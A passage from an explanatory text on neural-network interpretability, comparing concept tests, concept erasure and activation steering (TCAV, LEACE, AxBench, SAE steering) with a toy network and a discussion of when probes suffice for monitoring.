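They replaced it with a *permutation test*, which shuffles the concept labels, trains new CAVs on the shuffled data and counts how many of them score at least as far from 0.5 as the real one. Together with a change to the sensitivity measure, this reduced the false positives to zero after correction for multiple tests. However, Pfau and colleagues note that if the rest of the network is linear, no concept can pass the test, even one that the network relies on. Any fixed direction then has the same effect on every input, so the CAVs trained on shuffled labels also get scores of 0 or 1.

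Pfau and colleagues also replaced TCAV's derivative with a finite step along the CAV and measured how much the prediction changed. To test whether this predicts a concept's effect on individual images, they raised the contrast of all the cancerous tissue in a set of microscope images and trained a network on the result. They then changed each image's contrast by 3% and recorded the effect on the prediction. Given two images, the new method correctly picked the one more sensitive to contrast 83% to 92% of the time, depending on the layer. TCAV's derivative was right 45% to 70% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. On images of clothes with artificial textures, the new method reached only 64%, and they found that in most layers no single direction described the change of texture well.

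With either version, the best direction for detecting a concept can still be the wrong one for testing whether the network uses it. In the made-up network, a linear SVM trained on shadows finds the direction (1, −1), since a1 − a2 equals s exactly. A step in that direction lowers a2, which lowers the output. The TCAV score is therefore 0, and shadows seem to reduce the estimated distance in every image, even though a real shadow changes a1 and not a2.

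### Scores for regions

A curved region has no single direction to step along, so *Concept Activation Regions* defines the *TCAR score* as the share of a class's inputs whose activation vectors lie in the concept's region. This share is the recall of the rule "region implies class". The formula doesn't include the layers after the region, so replacing them all wouldn't change the score. The close match between TCAR scores and human annotations is therefore evidence that the region detects the concept well, but not that the network uses the region.

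The paper's appendix gives a version that does involve the later layers. It replaces the fixed CAV with the gradient of the concept density ρ:

S = ∇ρ(a)·∇h(a).

The density gradient helps when tigers and zebras occupy opposite quadrants. The tiger score rises along (1, 1) and the zebra score along (−1, −1), so moving along a single CAV cannot raise both. Moving along the density gradient can, because it points along (1, 1) at the tiger (0.5, 0.5) and along (−1, −1) at the zebra (−0.5, −0.5). But a tiger at (2, 2) lies beyond the centre of its cluster, where the density falls as the tiger score rises. Its sensitivity is therefore negative, which wrongly suggests that stripes lower its tiger score.

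### Erasing a concept

A more direct test removes the concept's information from the activation vectors and checks whether the network does worse. For a direction w of length 1, the basic operation is

a′ = a − (w·a)w,

which moves every point onto the plane where w·a′ = 0. A halfspace detector with direction w then gives the same answer for every input.

The choice of w matters here too. Erasing the SVM's direction in the made-up network sets both neurons to p + s/2, which makes the output depend on shadows when it didn't before. Erasing the difference of means, (1, 0), sets the neurons to (0, p) and correctly leaves the output unchanged.

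*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compares methods of erasing grammatical information from BERT, a language model that predicted 94% of the test words correctly. The older method, INLP, trains a linear SVM, erases its direction, and repeats both steps until probes fail. Mean projection erases one difference of means per class. LEACE provably removes all the information a linear probe could use. As a control, the researchers erased the same number of random directions.

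| Property erased | Method | Directions | Accuracy after erasing | After random erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | INLP | 779 | 9% | 5% |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79% | 94% |
| | LEACE | 41 | 87% | 94% |
| Part of speech, fine | INLP | 765 | 15% | 5% |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65% | 94% |
| | LEACE | 45 | 71% | 94% |
| Part of speech, coarse | INLP | 240 | 73% | 90% |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 87% | 94% |
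| | LEACE | 12 | 90% | 94% |

Mean projection and LEACE provide much more convincing evidence than INLP that BERT uses grammar, because removing the same number of random directions had little effect. INLP's evidence would seem the strongest without the last column, but random erasing did even more damage than INLP for two of the three properties.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the network the correct grammatical labels after applying mean projection or LEACE. Accuracy rose to about 97%, which suggests that the missing grammatical information had caused the drop. But accuracy was originally 94%, so the labels may have supplied better information than the network had before.

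*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) has a good check on whether erasing a probe's directions causes unintended damage to the model. The language models read instructions about putting objects into boxes and removing them. Erasing the directions in a few early layers made the models leave out the object just put in a box, but they still listed the other contents correctly. An erasure that damaged the models generally would probably have affected the other objects too.

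Erasure still can't separate a concept from a perfect correlate. If every shadow is on the left, the difference of means for "shadow" includes the difference in position, and erasing it makes the distance estimate worse even though the network doesn't use shadows. Linear erasure can also miss a concept that the network uses. If tigers and zebras are in opposite quadrants, the difference of means for stripes is zero, so erasure removes nothing.

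### Pushing activations across the boundary

Researchers can also move an activation vector into the concept's region by adding a multiple of the detector's direction, then check whether the output changes accordingly. In language models, this is called *steering*.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested the effect of pushing along a probe's direction in six sizes of Pythia at eight points in training. From the first of these points onwards, the probes had at least a 99% chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one. Yet in 43 of the 48 combinations, pushing along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing equally far in random directions, and larger pushes didn't help. In four of the other five, all early in training, the push made the answers worse. The one positive result could easily be luck, because 48 tests at the significance threshold used should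 produce about two false alarms, one positive and one negative.

The failures show that a direction may be good for reading a variable but bad for changing it. As Xun acknowledges, they don't show that the networks never use the information. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that probes on the full activation vectors were at least 99.9% accurate in every layer of two models that handle images and text, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Intervening along a single probe direction had a selective effect of 33 percentage points in Chameleon-7B and no significant effect in BAGEL.

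A larger study, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), also found that a good detector can be poor at steering. It tested both abilities on hundreds of concepts in Gemma-2, and the difference of means was among the best detectors. Steering was scored from 0 to 2, with higher scores for text that is fluent, relevant and about the concept. The difference of means scored only 0.32 and 0.16 in two layers of the 9B model, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

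*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measures how well the tokens that activate each SAE neuron match the tokens it promotes (its *input score*), and how much amplifying the neuron raises the probability of those promoted tokens (its *output score*). Few SAE neurons score high on both. One in an early layer responds to the word "primary", but amplifying it has no useful effect, and amplifying it further makes the text degenerate into "school school school". Amplifying one in a later layer makes the model write about hair, although its input score is zero.

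Selecting SAE neurons with high output scores raised the steering score from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. The "2–3x" improvement in the paper's abstract is consistent with a comparison to AxBench's lower figures for SAEs. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also disputes AxBench's conclusion and argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. If detection and steering usually involve different SAE neurons, the success or failure of steering is poor evidence about how accurately a region detects the concept.

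### What a proof adds

A proof can cover a whole region, whereas an intervention tests only the inputs that someone tries. The rule for class 1 in the toy network from 2019 holds for every activation vector in its region, however the vector was produced. Being in the region is therefore sufficient for the output, regardless of any correlation in the data.

But a proof about a region doesn't show which human concept the region corresponds to. Suppose the runway's centre line is at p = 5 in the made-up network. The rule "a2 > 5 implies an output above 5" is easy to prove. On the pictures from that one morning, "a2 > 5 implies shadow present" also has 100% precision. Someone who combined the two rules might conclude that the network places the plane on the left because of the shadow. Adding a shadow to a picture taken on the right would refute this, since only a1 would change. Editing the input,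 as Pfau and colleagues did with contrast, tests the link between the region and the concept.

### When correlation is enough

Labelling and monitoring don't require the network to use the concept. An engineer can use a1 − a2 > 0.5 to find all the pictures with shadows, even though the network's output doesn't depend on that condition. Xun similarly suggests that if information in language models becomes readable long before anyone can steer with it, probes may work as warning sensors even where steering fails. Whether the network uses the concept matters when the engineer wants to explain or correct an error. Removing the shadow information from the made-up network would fix none of its mistakes.

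A region that correlates with a concept can stop detecting it when the data change. Suppose the team returns in the afternoon, when only pictures from the right contain shadows. The precision and recall of the rule "a2 > 5" fall from 100% to zero, while a1 − a2 > 0.5 still works perfectly. Both detectors would have scored equally well on held-out pictures from the morning. Testing which one the network uses would have favoured a2 > 5, the wrong one, because the network's output depends entirely on a2. The engineer needs test pictures with and without shadows from both sides of the line, so that shadows and position vary independently.

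However, retraining can break the good detector more easily than the other one. The made-up network's output doesn't depend on a1, so further training could remove the shadow information without making the distance estimates worse. A monitor that relies on information the network doesn't use must therefore be retested on labelled examples after every update, even if the network's accuracy hasn't changed.
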